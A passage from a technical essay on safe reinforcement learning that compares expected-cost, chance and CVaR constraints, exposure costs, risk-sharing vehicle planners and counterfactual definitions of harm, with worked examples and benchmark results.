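None of them produced a tail-safe policy. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. The third and fourth methods failed in the same way on PointButton1, with worst-tenth costs of 200 to 420. Robots that achieve almost nothing might still incur such high costs if they stop inside a hazard, which adds a cost at every step. The study does not establish whether this is the cause, but it would be consistent with the most costly navigation episodes of another algorithm, in which violations built up over much of the run.

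The 38 runs provide limited evidence of this failure. Each tested a different configuration, with no repeats, and the researchers measured the final tail in the same way for only 17 policies, one of which had no constraint.

### Where control of the tail succeeded

Results were much better on the four locomotion tasks, where robots incur costs for speeding. Tetteh and Fleming tested their algorithm OQ-SAC, which penalizes the top four of 16 predicted cost quantiles and explores by shifting its actions towards high predicted reward and low predicted cost. It was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d, it was tail-safe in four runs out of five and narrowly missed in the other, with a worst-tenth cost of 28.3.

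On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a worst-tenth cost of 597, while OQ-SAC incurred no cost and still achieved a return of 2,868. On Hopper, OQ-SAC had a worst-tenth cost of 1, compared with 97 for SAC-Lagrangian, but its return was also lower, at 877 compared with 1,164.

Penalizing the tail was not necessary for these successes. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized mean cost was also tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks on which ordinary methods had the worst tails, and its return on Hopper was higher. Lowering SAC-Lagrangian's budget for mean cost during training, to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, made it tail-safe on both tasks. Each of these SAC-Lagrangian results came from a single run, and the HalfCheetah policy had a return of only 1,693. Still, they show that a designer can sometimes control the tail by limiting mean cost, without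 lowering the budget as far as 2.5, the level that would guarantee tail safety.

OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks in the second set of tests, as did SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. The lowest worst-tenth cost was 76, and the policies that achieved it had a mean cost of only 8 and a return of about zero.

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of those on Walker2d, usually with a high return. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

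Part of this follows from the definitions. A worst-tenth cost of at most 25 implies that no more than 10% of episodes exceed 25, so a policy that is safe in only a small share of its episodes cannot pass. But frequent safe episodes are not enough either, as a test with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 shows:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
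| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, only six episodes in a hundred went over budget, but the average cost of those six must have been at least 177 for the worst tenth of episodes to average 116.2. The researchers trained only one policy for each number of hazards, so the irregular result may be due to chance variation in training.

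The main weakness of the explanation is that at least one algorithm controlled the tail on each locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task. These two kinds of task differ in more than how often episodes are both safe and well rewarded. In a locomotion task, a robot can avoid a speeding cost by slowing down, whereas in a navigation task it may have to pass hazards to reach its goal. Tetteh and Fleming also set OQ-SAC's multiplier by hand for each task, and most of their results come from three training runs, with each estimate of the tail based on only ten episodes. They claim only that safe, well-rewarded episodes are associated with control of the tail, not that they cause it.

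## Do these constraints treat risk itself as a harm?

Limits on expected cost, the probability of a bad outcome and CVaR all apply to a policy's distribution of costs. If a policy has a 10% chance of injuring someone on each delivery and the tolerance is 5%, it breaks the chance constraint even on the nine in ten deliveries that injure nobody. In this respect, all three limits resemble a ban on risking harm.

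A model of risk-harm must count exposure to risk as a loss even when it injures nobody, so banning risky policies isn't enough. If cost means injury, a dangerous delivery that injures nobody has an episode cost of 0. The designer rejects the policy, but the model assigns no loss to the passers-by exposed to the risk.

The limits also handle degrees of risk poorly. With a tolerance of 5%, a policy with no chance of injury and one with a 4.9% chance both pass, and the agent will choose the riskier one for any gain in reward, however small. Limits on expected cost and CVaR have the same effect when the policy is well below them. At the limit, the Lagrange multiplier sets a trade-off between extra risk and reward, but it does not measure how bad the exposure is for anyone.

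### What a threshold leaves out

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of an automated car that approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. The car has four options:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed of impact | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.001 | 15 m/s | none |
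| Brake gently | 0.01 | about 13 m/s | slows traffic |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | none | slows traffic, jolts passengers |
| Move one metre sideways | 0 | none | leaves the centre of the lane |

Gentle braking makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross. The method ranks the rules by importance, with collisions first, and scores each option on each rule by the amount that its risk exceeds a threshold:

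score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.001, the best option is to keep speed and lane. Moving one metre sideways would remove the danger to the pedestrians, but that danger already carries no penalty, while leaving the centre of the lane does. Wongpiromsarn defends this feature because it keeps the most important rule from determining every choice, so less important rules can matter too. That is sensible for controlling a car, but if exposure to a 0.001 chance of being hit were even a small harm to the pedestrians, it should carry some weight against the penalty for moving one metre sideways.

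### Thresholds as rules about permissible risk

A threshold makes more sense as a rule about which risks an agent may impose, since imposing a risk can be wrong even if it harms nobody. Placani calls an action wrongful when, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to perform it. Reading the threshold as a rule of this kind explains why risk below the limit is not penalized, since an agent does nothing wrong by imposing a risk that the rule permits.

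Traffic law already contains rules of this kind. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that speed limits and safe following distances implicitly balance acceptable risk against the flow of traffic. They leave their own planner's acceptable level of risk to social consensus. This fits Placani's observation that a risk-loving community may tolerate conduct that a more cautious one would consider too risky.

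A fixed tolerance is still a crude rule for permitting actions, because whether an action is permissible depends partly on its benefits, which the tolerance ignores. A 5% tolerance forbids a 6% risk of bruising someone to deliver a defibrillator in time, but allows a 4% risk of the same bruise to deliver a pizza two seconds sooner. A designer can set a different tolerance for each task, but then the designer does the moral weighing outside the model.

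A hard limit also can't rank the options when all of them break it. Wongpiromsarn's score can, because it increases with the excess above the threshold, so a 6% risk is better than a 60% risk even if both are too high. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly let their planner exceed the maximum acceptable risk only when it has no other option, and the planner then chooses based on risk alone, not comfort or speed.

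Finally, people usually judge particular acts, whereas the constraint applies to a policy. The robot that drew lots stayed within its budget on average but exceeded it on its drives down the busy street, and a rule about permissible risking should presumably apply to each of those drives. The permissibility reading therefore fits the form of these limits better than risk-harm does, but it fits best when the designer applies the limit to each act and adjusts it for what is at stake.

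### Charging for exposure instead of injury

So far, cost has meant injury, and risk has entered the model only through the statistic that the designer limits. Risk can also enter through the cost signal, as an exposure cost that the agent incurs whenever it puts someone at risk. This cost equals the probability of injury multiplied by its severity. If a robot passes a child with a 1% chance of causing an injury of severity 100, it incurs a cost of 1 at that moment, and that cost remains even if the child is unhurt. If the chance were 50%, the cost would be 50.

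An exposure cost therefore passes the tests on injury and degree. The speeding costs in Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tasks pass the test on injury but not the one on degree, because they are the same however far the robot exceeds the speed threshold.

Engineers have penalized exposure to risk in planning for some time. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent awarded to Google in 2015, in which an automated vehicle is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. The vehicle could see more from the next lane, at a small risk of a crash. The patent's example multiplies the magnitude of each outcome by its probability, with no threshold below which the crash risk stops counting. A collision with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so its risk is 2. Interference with a planned right turn has a magnitude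 of 50 and is certain, so its risk is 50, which is 25 times as large.

### Why an expected-cost limit cannot tell them apart

If the designer limits only the expected cost, it makes no difference whether the agent incurs a cost for injuries or for exposing people to the risk of injury. Let I_t be 1 if the agent's action at step t injures someone and 0 otherwise, and give every injury a severity of 1. Let p_t be the probability of an injury at step t, given the history so far and the action the agent has just chosen. The injury cost of the step is I_t and its exposure cost is p_t.

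The value of p_t can differ from run to run, because the robot may reach step t in a crowd or on an empty street. Its average over all runs is the overall probability of an injury at that step, which is also the average of I_t. Adding up the steps gives

E[Σ p_t] = Σ P(I_t = 1) = E[Σ I_t]

Expected total exposure therefore equals the expected number of injuries. This holds even if the risks are not independent, and weighting injuries by severity changes both totals equally. So a CMDP with exposure costs permits the same policies as one with injury costs and the same budget, and it has the same best policy and multiplier.

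Assigning costs to both exposure and injury does not help either. If an exposure to probability p of injury has cost p and an injury has a further cost of 1, every policy's expected cost is double what it would be if only injuries counted, which has the same effect as halving the budget. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could not tell whether its designer believed in risk-harm or was just stricter about injuries. The difference would appear only in the costs recorded for a single run, where a dangerous delivery that injured nobody has a positive cost if exposure counts and none if only injuries do. That record would matter to anyone deciding whom to compensate.

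The equality depends on a charge that is proportional to the true probability. (What happens when the agent's probabilities are wrong is a separate problem.) It fails if an injury absorbs the earlier risk-harm, as Finkelstein and Placani propose. Someone exposed to probability p then suffers p if she is unhurt and 1 if she is injured, so her expected harm is

(1 − p) × p + p × 1 = 2p − p²

On this view, a hundred people who each face a 1% risk of injury have a total expected harm of 1.99, while one person who is certain to be injured has an expected harm of 1, even though the expected number of injuries is 1 in both cases. An expected-cost limit of 1.5 would therefore allow the certain injury and forbid the hundred small risks. This strange result is a reason to doubt absorption.

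### Where the two accountings diverge

A chance constraint does separate exposure from injury, because it depends on how the total varies between runs. Suppose a robot imposes 100 independent risks of 1% in every run. Its total exposure is exactly 1 each time, but the number of injuries varies:

| | Exposure cost | Injury cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the total exceeds 2 | 0 | 0.079 |
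| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 1 | 3.4 |

If the designer allows the total to exceed 2 in at most 5% of runs, the policy satisfies the constraint for total exposure but violates it for total injuries. The same is true of a CVaR limit of 2.

Counting exposure to risk can be stricter than counting injuries. Suppose each delivery has a 4% chance of injury, and a constraint allows the cost to be above zero in at most 5% of deliveries. The constraint is met if the cost counts injuries, which occur on 4% of deliveries, but violated if it counts exposure, because every delivery puts someone at risk.

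Constraints on exposure costs can fail to limit the rare disasters that chance and CVaR constraints are meant to control. Routes A, B and C all have an exposure cost of 1 on every delivery, because each has a mean injury cost of 1. Their exposure costs therefore have the same mean, VaR and CVaR, so none of the kinds of constraint discussed here can distinguish the routes by exposure cost alone. A designer who wants to count exposure and still avoid disasters needs separate limits on exposure and on injuries.

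Still, exposure varies if the robot puts people in more danger on some deliveries than on others. The robot that draws lots has an exposure cost of 4 on a quarter of its deliveries and 0 on the rest. This policy meets an expected-cost budget of 1, but a chance constraint that let exposure exceed 1 on at most 5% of deliveries would rule it out. Such a constraint partly takes account of the individual drive down the busy street, not just the average over deliveries.

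### Who bears the risk

Neither accounting passes the test on persons, because both add the costs of everyone affected into one total. Suppose one robot delivers to the same customer 100 times, with a 1% risk of injuring her on each visit, and another visits 100 customers once each at the same risk per visit. Total exposure is 1 in both cases. The number of injuries also has the same distribution, if the risks are independent and the single customer can be injured more than once. Either both robots therefore satisfy a given constraint on the total, or neither does. But the single customer has a 63% chance of at least one injury, while each of the hundred has a 1% chance.

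The obvious remedy is a separate cost C_i and budget d_i for each person i:

E[C_i] ≤ d_i for every person i

These are ordinary CMDP constraints, so the linear program still applies. With a budget of 0.05 per person, the robot that always visits the same customer violates the constraints and the other robot satisfies them.

Per-person limits don't control the total risk. If a fleet exposes 10,000 people to a 1% risk of injury each, every person's risk can be within the limit, but the expected number of injuries is 100. The designer therefore needs a limit on the total as well. The robot also has to identify the people it endangers. It can do this easily for regular customers, but not for strangers in the street, for whom nobody can set a limit in advance. Recording each person's exposure would also mean tracking people, and they might reasonably object to that.

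### Planners that share out risk in traffic

Researchers on automated vehicles have come closest to building these distinctions into working software. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues generates many trajectories for the car. For each one, it calculates the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm to that person, taken at the most dangerous moment. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, angle and area of impact, but not on age or gender. The planner first looks for trajectories within the maximum acceptable risk, then picks the one with the best overall score for risk, comfort and travel time.

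The risk part of that cost is a weighted sum of four terms:

- the average risk to all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable;
- a deduction for road users who are themselves responsible for the danger.

The second term makes the planner take into account how the risk is distributed. If ten people each face a 1% chance of a collision with a harm of 1, the average risk is 0.01 and the average difference is 0. If one of them faces a 10% chance and the others none, the average risk is still 0.01, but the average difference rises to 0.02.

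The same term can also favour endangering someone for nobody's benefit. If one road user faces a risk of 0.10 and another faces none, the average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.10, which total 0.15. If both face a risk of 0.10, the average is 0.10 and the difference is 0, so the total falls to 0.10. The greatest possible harm is the same in both cases. With equal weights, which the researchers used in their tests, the formula therefore gives a lower, and so better, total when the second person is also in danger. Philosophers call this problem with equality levelling down. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a critical comment on the planner. It objects that some of the principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues,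 2026).

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the risk to the car. Among the hundred highest risks, those to the car were similar under both planners, but those to other road users were much lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. But the harm that other road users suffered in simulated accidents was about the same. The researchers attribute this to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in their risk model. Both explanations are plausible, because exposure to risk has to match actual injury only on average, and only if the estimated probabilities are right. The experiments did not test the deduction for responsibility.

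The cap on acceptable risk applies to a single planned trajectory, and the planner makes a new plan at every time step, so the cap is not quite a budget for each person's total risk. If a cyclist rides beside the car for a mile, the planner does not count the risks she has already borne.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, turned the first three terms into an exposure cost for a CMDP. Their agent learned in simulations based on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes, and they tested it on 75 others. Actual collisions reduced its reward, so the agent paid for exposure and injury separately. With the strictest of three cost limits, the results were:

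| Agent's cost | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to all road users | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Risk to the car only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| None | 0.398 | 0.082 |

The agent that considered others was no less safe here than the selfish agent, except that with the loosest limit the selfish agent had the lower risk to itself. The differences between these two agents are small compared with the variation in their results. The benefit of having an exposure cost is much clearer. In one left turn across oncoming traffic, the agent without such a cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, and its risk to others reached 0.7. It did not hit anything, so an injury cost would have been zero.

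These risk values are not true probabilities of injury, though. Li and Okhrin base the collision probability on how close the car's planned position is to the other road user's predicted position, and it equals 1 if the two coincide, however uncertain the prediction. Expected exposure calculated from such a score therefore doesn't equal expected injuries. Averaging over road users creates another problem, which Geisslinger and colleagues' planner shares. If a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.10 and nine pedestrians at no risk come into view, the pedestrians' average falls to 0.01, although she is in as much danger as before. A fixed cost limit could therefore forbid a manoeuvre on a quiet street and allow it on a crowded one.

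Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize the 2022 planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A collision may injure a cyclist far more than the car's passengers, and a driver who has the car in her blind spot can't predict its movements as well as it can predict hers. They therefore calculate risk separately from the perspective of the car and of every other road user, and compare planners that minimize the car's risk, the others' risk or the average of the two.

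In 683 simulated scenarios, minimizing the average risk instead of the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the car waited for another vehicle to pass instead of turning in front of it. Minimizing only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making the others much safer. The other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's movements, so the size of the benefit in real traffic is unknown. The method can shift risk between the car and everyone else, but because it averages the risk to the other road users, it has no term for how that risk is distributed among them.

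## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened

An ordinary cost function counts an injury in full whether or not the agent made any difference to it. If a patient dies after a treatment, the cost is one death, even if she would have died without it. But harming someone means making her worse off than she would have been, or should have been, so a model of harm needs a baseline.

According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm and turns it into a quantity that an agent can calculate.

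### Counterfactual harm

The calculation requires a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that give each outcome from the agent's action and from background facts, such as a patient's genes. The background facts vary from person to person, but they stay the same when the model compares two actions for one person. In simplified form, the harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

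The sum is over every outcome y\* that the default action might have had. P(y\* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y\* for this person, given what actually happened, and U is her utility.

Harm is measured against a default action, which need not be doing nothing. For a new drug, the default might be a placebo. For a doctor who neglects a patient, it might be the treatment that clinical guidelines require, so doing nothing counts as harm. A passer-by with no duty of care has a different default, so under this definition he fails to benefit the patient but does not harm her.

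Before acting, an agent can average h over the possible outcomes to get the expected harm. Expected benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and the two are related by

E[U | action] − E[U | default] = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm in return for an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues propose that it should instead maximize a harm-penalized utility, U − λh. The designer chooses λ, the degree of harm aversion, whereas the multiplier in a CMDP depends on the budget. With λ = 2, the agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if the expected benefit rises by at least three units.

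### Two treatments with the same death rate

Suppose half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 20% of patients die. In the causal model, three independent background facts determine each patient's outcome: whether she would recover untreated, whether treatment 1 works for her, and whether she is allergic to treatment 2.

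| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50% | 40% |
| Survives, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Dies, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20% | 10% |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the third row is the expected counterfactual harm relative to no treatment, and the second row is the expected benefit. The expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.3, which equals the increase in the survival rate.

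If the cost is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, none of the three limits can distinguish the treatments. Both treatments have a mean cost of 0.2, a 0.2 probability of a cost above zero and, at α = 0.05, a CVaR of 1. Their cost distributions are identical, so changing the budget, tolerance or tail level makes no difference.

The harm-penalized utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any harm-averse agent chooses treatment 1. Richens and colleagues state that doctors also choose it. But harm aversion can lead to more deaths. If only treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ above 3 prefers to treat nobody, because leaving patients untreated has a harm-penalized utility of 0.5. Half of the patients then die, compared with a fifth under treatment 2.

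### The investment assistant

In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1).

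| Agent | Quantity it maximizes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Return-maximizing | expected return | K = 20 |
| Risk-averse | expected return − λ × variance | K between 1.6 and 20, or cancels |
| Harm-averse | expected return − λ × expected harm | K = 20 if λ is below about 11.9, otherwise the trade |

The risk-averse agent never makes the trade, although the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever happens. Her investment already has a large variance, and the agent counts this against the trade as if the trade had caused it. As λ rises, the agent chooses smaller values of K until, at a λ of about 1.6, it switches to cancelling. Cancelling makes Alice worse off in the 58% of cases where her investment would have returned more than $80.

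Cancelling is a mistake only if Alice cares solely about her expected return, as the example assumes. If she dislikes risk, she might prefer $80 to a gamble with a 16% chance of a negative return. The harm-averse agent is not especially cautious. With λ = 10, it still multiplies her investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. It does so because the expected benefit, about $2,058, is 13 times the expected harm of $158.

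### Drug doses

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The default was no drug. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2% reduced it by 90%.

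These are predictions of the model, and nobody gave patients the lower doses to test them. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug, so it leaves out side effects that do not affect the symptom score. The calculation also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's outcome would have been the same at every dose. Nobody can check this in a trial because each patient receives only one dose at a time.

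### A theorem about changed environments

Penalizing a death more after treatment 2 than after treatment 1 is not a general substitute for a causal model. Richens and colleagues prove that no such adjustment prevents strictly harmful actions in every environment. An action is strictly harmful if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. The theorem covers objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the actual outcome, including reward minus a fixed multiple of an ordinary cost.

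The theorem assumes a single decision, no hidden factor that influences both action and outcome, and a person whose utility depends on outcomes in a weak sense, meaning that for the default action and two others, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. Under these assumptions, for every objective of the stated kind, some change in how actions lead to outcomes allows a policy to maximize the objective and still be strictly harmful. Retraining the agent in the changed environment does not prevent this.

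Suppose the patient population changes so that treatment 1 kills 20% of patients, all of whom would have recovered untreated, while treatment 2 fails only patients who would have died anyway. Both death rates are still 20%. An agent with the extra penalty for deaths after treatment 2 still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

An agent that maximizes harm-penalized utility is never strictly harmful if λ is positive, but this result assumes that the agent has the correct causal model. In the changed population, the agent could not detect the change from the death rates either, so somebody would have to supply the new model. The theorem shows only that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely or that the resulting harm would be large.

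### Harm as causing a bad outcome

The counterfactual account has trouble when one threat prevents another. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) imagine an automated car approaching a stationary car. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. He would have been hurt much more severely if the car had done nothing, so by that comparison it has not harmed him, though Bob may think it has because it caused his injuries.

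They replace the default action with a default utility, the level of well-being that serves as the standard. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- her outcome is worse than the default utility;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The test for causation allows other facts to be held fixed as they actually were, such as the fact that the car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If that fact is held fixed and the swerve is removed, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him. It did not "strictly" harm him, because he would really have been worse off without it. If the car could have alerted Bob in time for him to avoid both obstacles, as he claims, then it strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute between Bob and the manufacturer, but it shows that they disagree about which options the car had.

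Richens and colleagues can reach similar verdicts by ignoring some of the causal paths from the act to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller has no rule for choosing which paths to ignore, but their own test has a similar weakness. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer does not. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the definition from Beckers and colleagues the officer harmed him.

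### Which default?

*Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), extends the rival definition to amounts and probabilities. The amount of harm is the shortfall from the default utility or from the better alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Taking a cure as the default for the two treatments gives different figures from before:

| | Default action: no treatment | Default utility: cured |
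|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0.46 |

Treatment 1 now harms the patients who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2, who make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the total. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed later. The last figure follows in the same way, because 92% of the patients who die untreated would have survived with at least one of the treatments.

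Beckers and colleagues object to the first column because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This objection is serious for minimizing harm alone, but weaker for harm-penalized utility, which also counts the lives saved. Even then, an agent with λ above 3 prefers no treatment to treatment 2. In defence of the first column, medical trials usually compare a drug with a placebo, and people would not normally call a drug harmful just because another drug would have worked better.

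The mathematics does not determine which kind of default to use. In another case from *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can stay on medication that keeps her stable or have surgery that will probably cure her but may kill her. If the default is full health, surgery causes less expected harm as long as the chance of death is below one half. If the default is instead her present condition, and her prospects are unchanged, the medication causes no harm and surgery causes some.

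Beckers and colleagues also question whether expected harm is the right way to total harm. Suppose the chance of a fatal accident is one in a million per trip at the speed limit and half that at 80% of the limit. Expected harm is lower at the slower speed if death is bad enough, but most people prefer the faster one. They can reproduce this preference by giving very small probabilities a weight of zero. This is plausible as a description of how people choose but dangerous as a rule for a manufacturer, because over ten million trips the faster speed would cause five more expected deaths, and the rule would give them no weight.

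### What outcome data cannot reveal

A randomized trial can show that 20% of patients die with treatment 2 and 50% without it, but not how many of the 20% would have survived untreated, because nobody observes the same patient both ways. With those two rates, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Treatment 1 has the same death rate, so the same range applies. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from assumptions about how the treatments work.

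A similar limit applies to outsiders trying to infer how much harm an AI system's decisions involve according to its own internal model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers who see the system's behaviour and its results can only narrow the answer to a range.

The trial does show the difference between the probabilities of benefit and harm, which equals the change in the survival rate. This is all an agent with λ = 0 needs. If an agent gives harm more weight than benefit, its decision depends on a quantity that the trial does not determine. Beckers and colleagues describe a recent dispute in medicine on this point. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive, while Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to consider the probabilities of benefit and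 harm separately.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) addresses the same problem in sequential decisions. Its agent maximizes the outcome minus a penalty for the harm rate, which is the probability that an action has a worse outcome for an individual than a reference action would have had. In the paper's introductory example, four patients are treated in two stages. Operating on all four at both stages gives a total outcome of 30 and an average harm rate of one half. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the average harm rate.

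To estimate that rate from data, they have to assume a correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions. With normal distributions, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 24% for ρ = 0, 16% for ρ = 0.5 and 1% for ρ = 0.9. The data cannot determine ρ, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. A limit of 5% on the harm rate would be met at one end of this range and badly violated at the other.

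### Putting a risk constraint on counterfactual harm

With a causal model and a default, a designer can replace the ordinary cost with counterfactual harm and still use any of the three kinds of limit. Relative to no treatment, treatment 1 causes no harm on any measure. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, a 0.1 probability of harming a patient, and a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.05. A chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.05 would allow treatment 1 and forbid treatment 2.

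A constraint also avoids the investment assistant's sudden jump from the safe trade to K = 20. Above K = 1, expected return and expected harm both rise linearly with K, so a fixed penalty makes the agent multiply the investment either as much as possible or not at all. If expected harm is limited to $5, the agent chooses K = 1.6, with an expected return of $160. A chance constraint that allows harm in at most 5% of cases is stricter and keeps K at 1, because raising K harms Alice in 16% of cases and lowering it or cancelling the trade harms her in more than half.

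To use a chance or CVaR constraint, the designer must decide what counts as the harm to one person. The formula for h averages over what the model leaves unknown about that person. Every patient who dies after treatment 2 therefore has a harm of 0.5, although in the model the treatment killed half of them and the other half would have died anyway. Treatment 2 would satisfy a constraint that allowed a harm above 0.5 in at most 5% of cases if harm were measured by these averages, but would violate it if harm were measured by what each patient actually suffered.

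Even with a suitable baseline, counterfactual harm is still a form of outcome-harm. A patient who survives treatment 2 has a harm of 0, although she ran a risk of dying from it. An exposure cost of 0.1 per patient would record that risk but, as with ordinary injuries, would not change whether a limit on the expected total is met.

For the delivery robot, the baseline matters little if the default is to stay in the depot, since almost every passer-by would then have been unhurt. It matters more if the robot replaces a human courier. Suppose both would take Route A, each with an independent 10% chance of injuring the same passer-by at a cost of 10. The robot's expected counterfactual harm is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, although it is no more dangerous than the courier. This is because the measure counts cases where the robot injures her and the courier would not have, but does not subtract the equally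 likely cases where only the courier would have injured her.

In a long episode, the modeller must also choose when to apply the default. Li and colleagues compare actions step by step, and only by their immediate outcomes. If the default at each step were to do nothing, a robot that had knocked someone into the road could leave her there without being counted as causing further harm. Fixing the default at the start of the episode would make the robot responsible for everything that followed, but the causal model would then have to predict a whole course of events that never took place.

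## How errors in estimated probabilities change what the agent may do

Whether cost means injury, exposure or counterfactual harm, the agent has to use estimated probabilities to apply its limit. Suppose the delivery robot knows that an injury on Route B has a cost of 100 but has to estimate its probability, p. If p is at most 0.05, the route's mean cost is 100p and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100p / 0.05 = 2,000p. An error of 0.001 in p therefore changes the mean by 0.1 and CVaR by 2, twenty times as much.

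| Estimated p | Mean | CVaR | Mean at most 1 | CVaR at most 15 | P(*C* > 5) at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.01 (true value) | 1 | 20 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.02 | 2 | 40 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.06 | 6 | 100 | fails | fails | fails |

Under CVaR, the decision changes at an estimated probability of 0.0075, so a robot that underestimates the true value of 0.01 by a quarter will take a route it should avoid. The chance constraint allows the route for every estimate up to 0.05, five times the true value, and forbids it above that.

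The factor of twenty does not by itself make CVaR less reliable, because on this route a CVaR of at most 15 is the same condition as a mean of at most 0.75, so both verdicts change at the same p. An error matters when it is larger than the distance between the true probability and the point where the verdict changes, which depends on the budget. On Route A, the chance constraint is more sensitive to errors in p than CVaR is. The route's CVaR is 10 for any p of 0.05 or more, but the chance constraint starts to allow the route if the robot estimates p at 0.05 instead of 0.10.

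Errors in estimated severity can also change the robot's choice. If it rates an injury on Route B at 70 instead of 100, it calculates a CVaR of 14 and takes the route. This mistake doesn't affect the chance constraint, because both values are above its threshold.

### How much data rare events need

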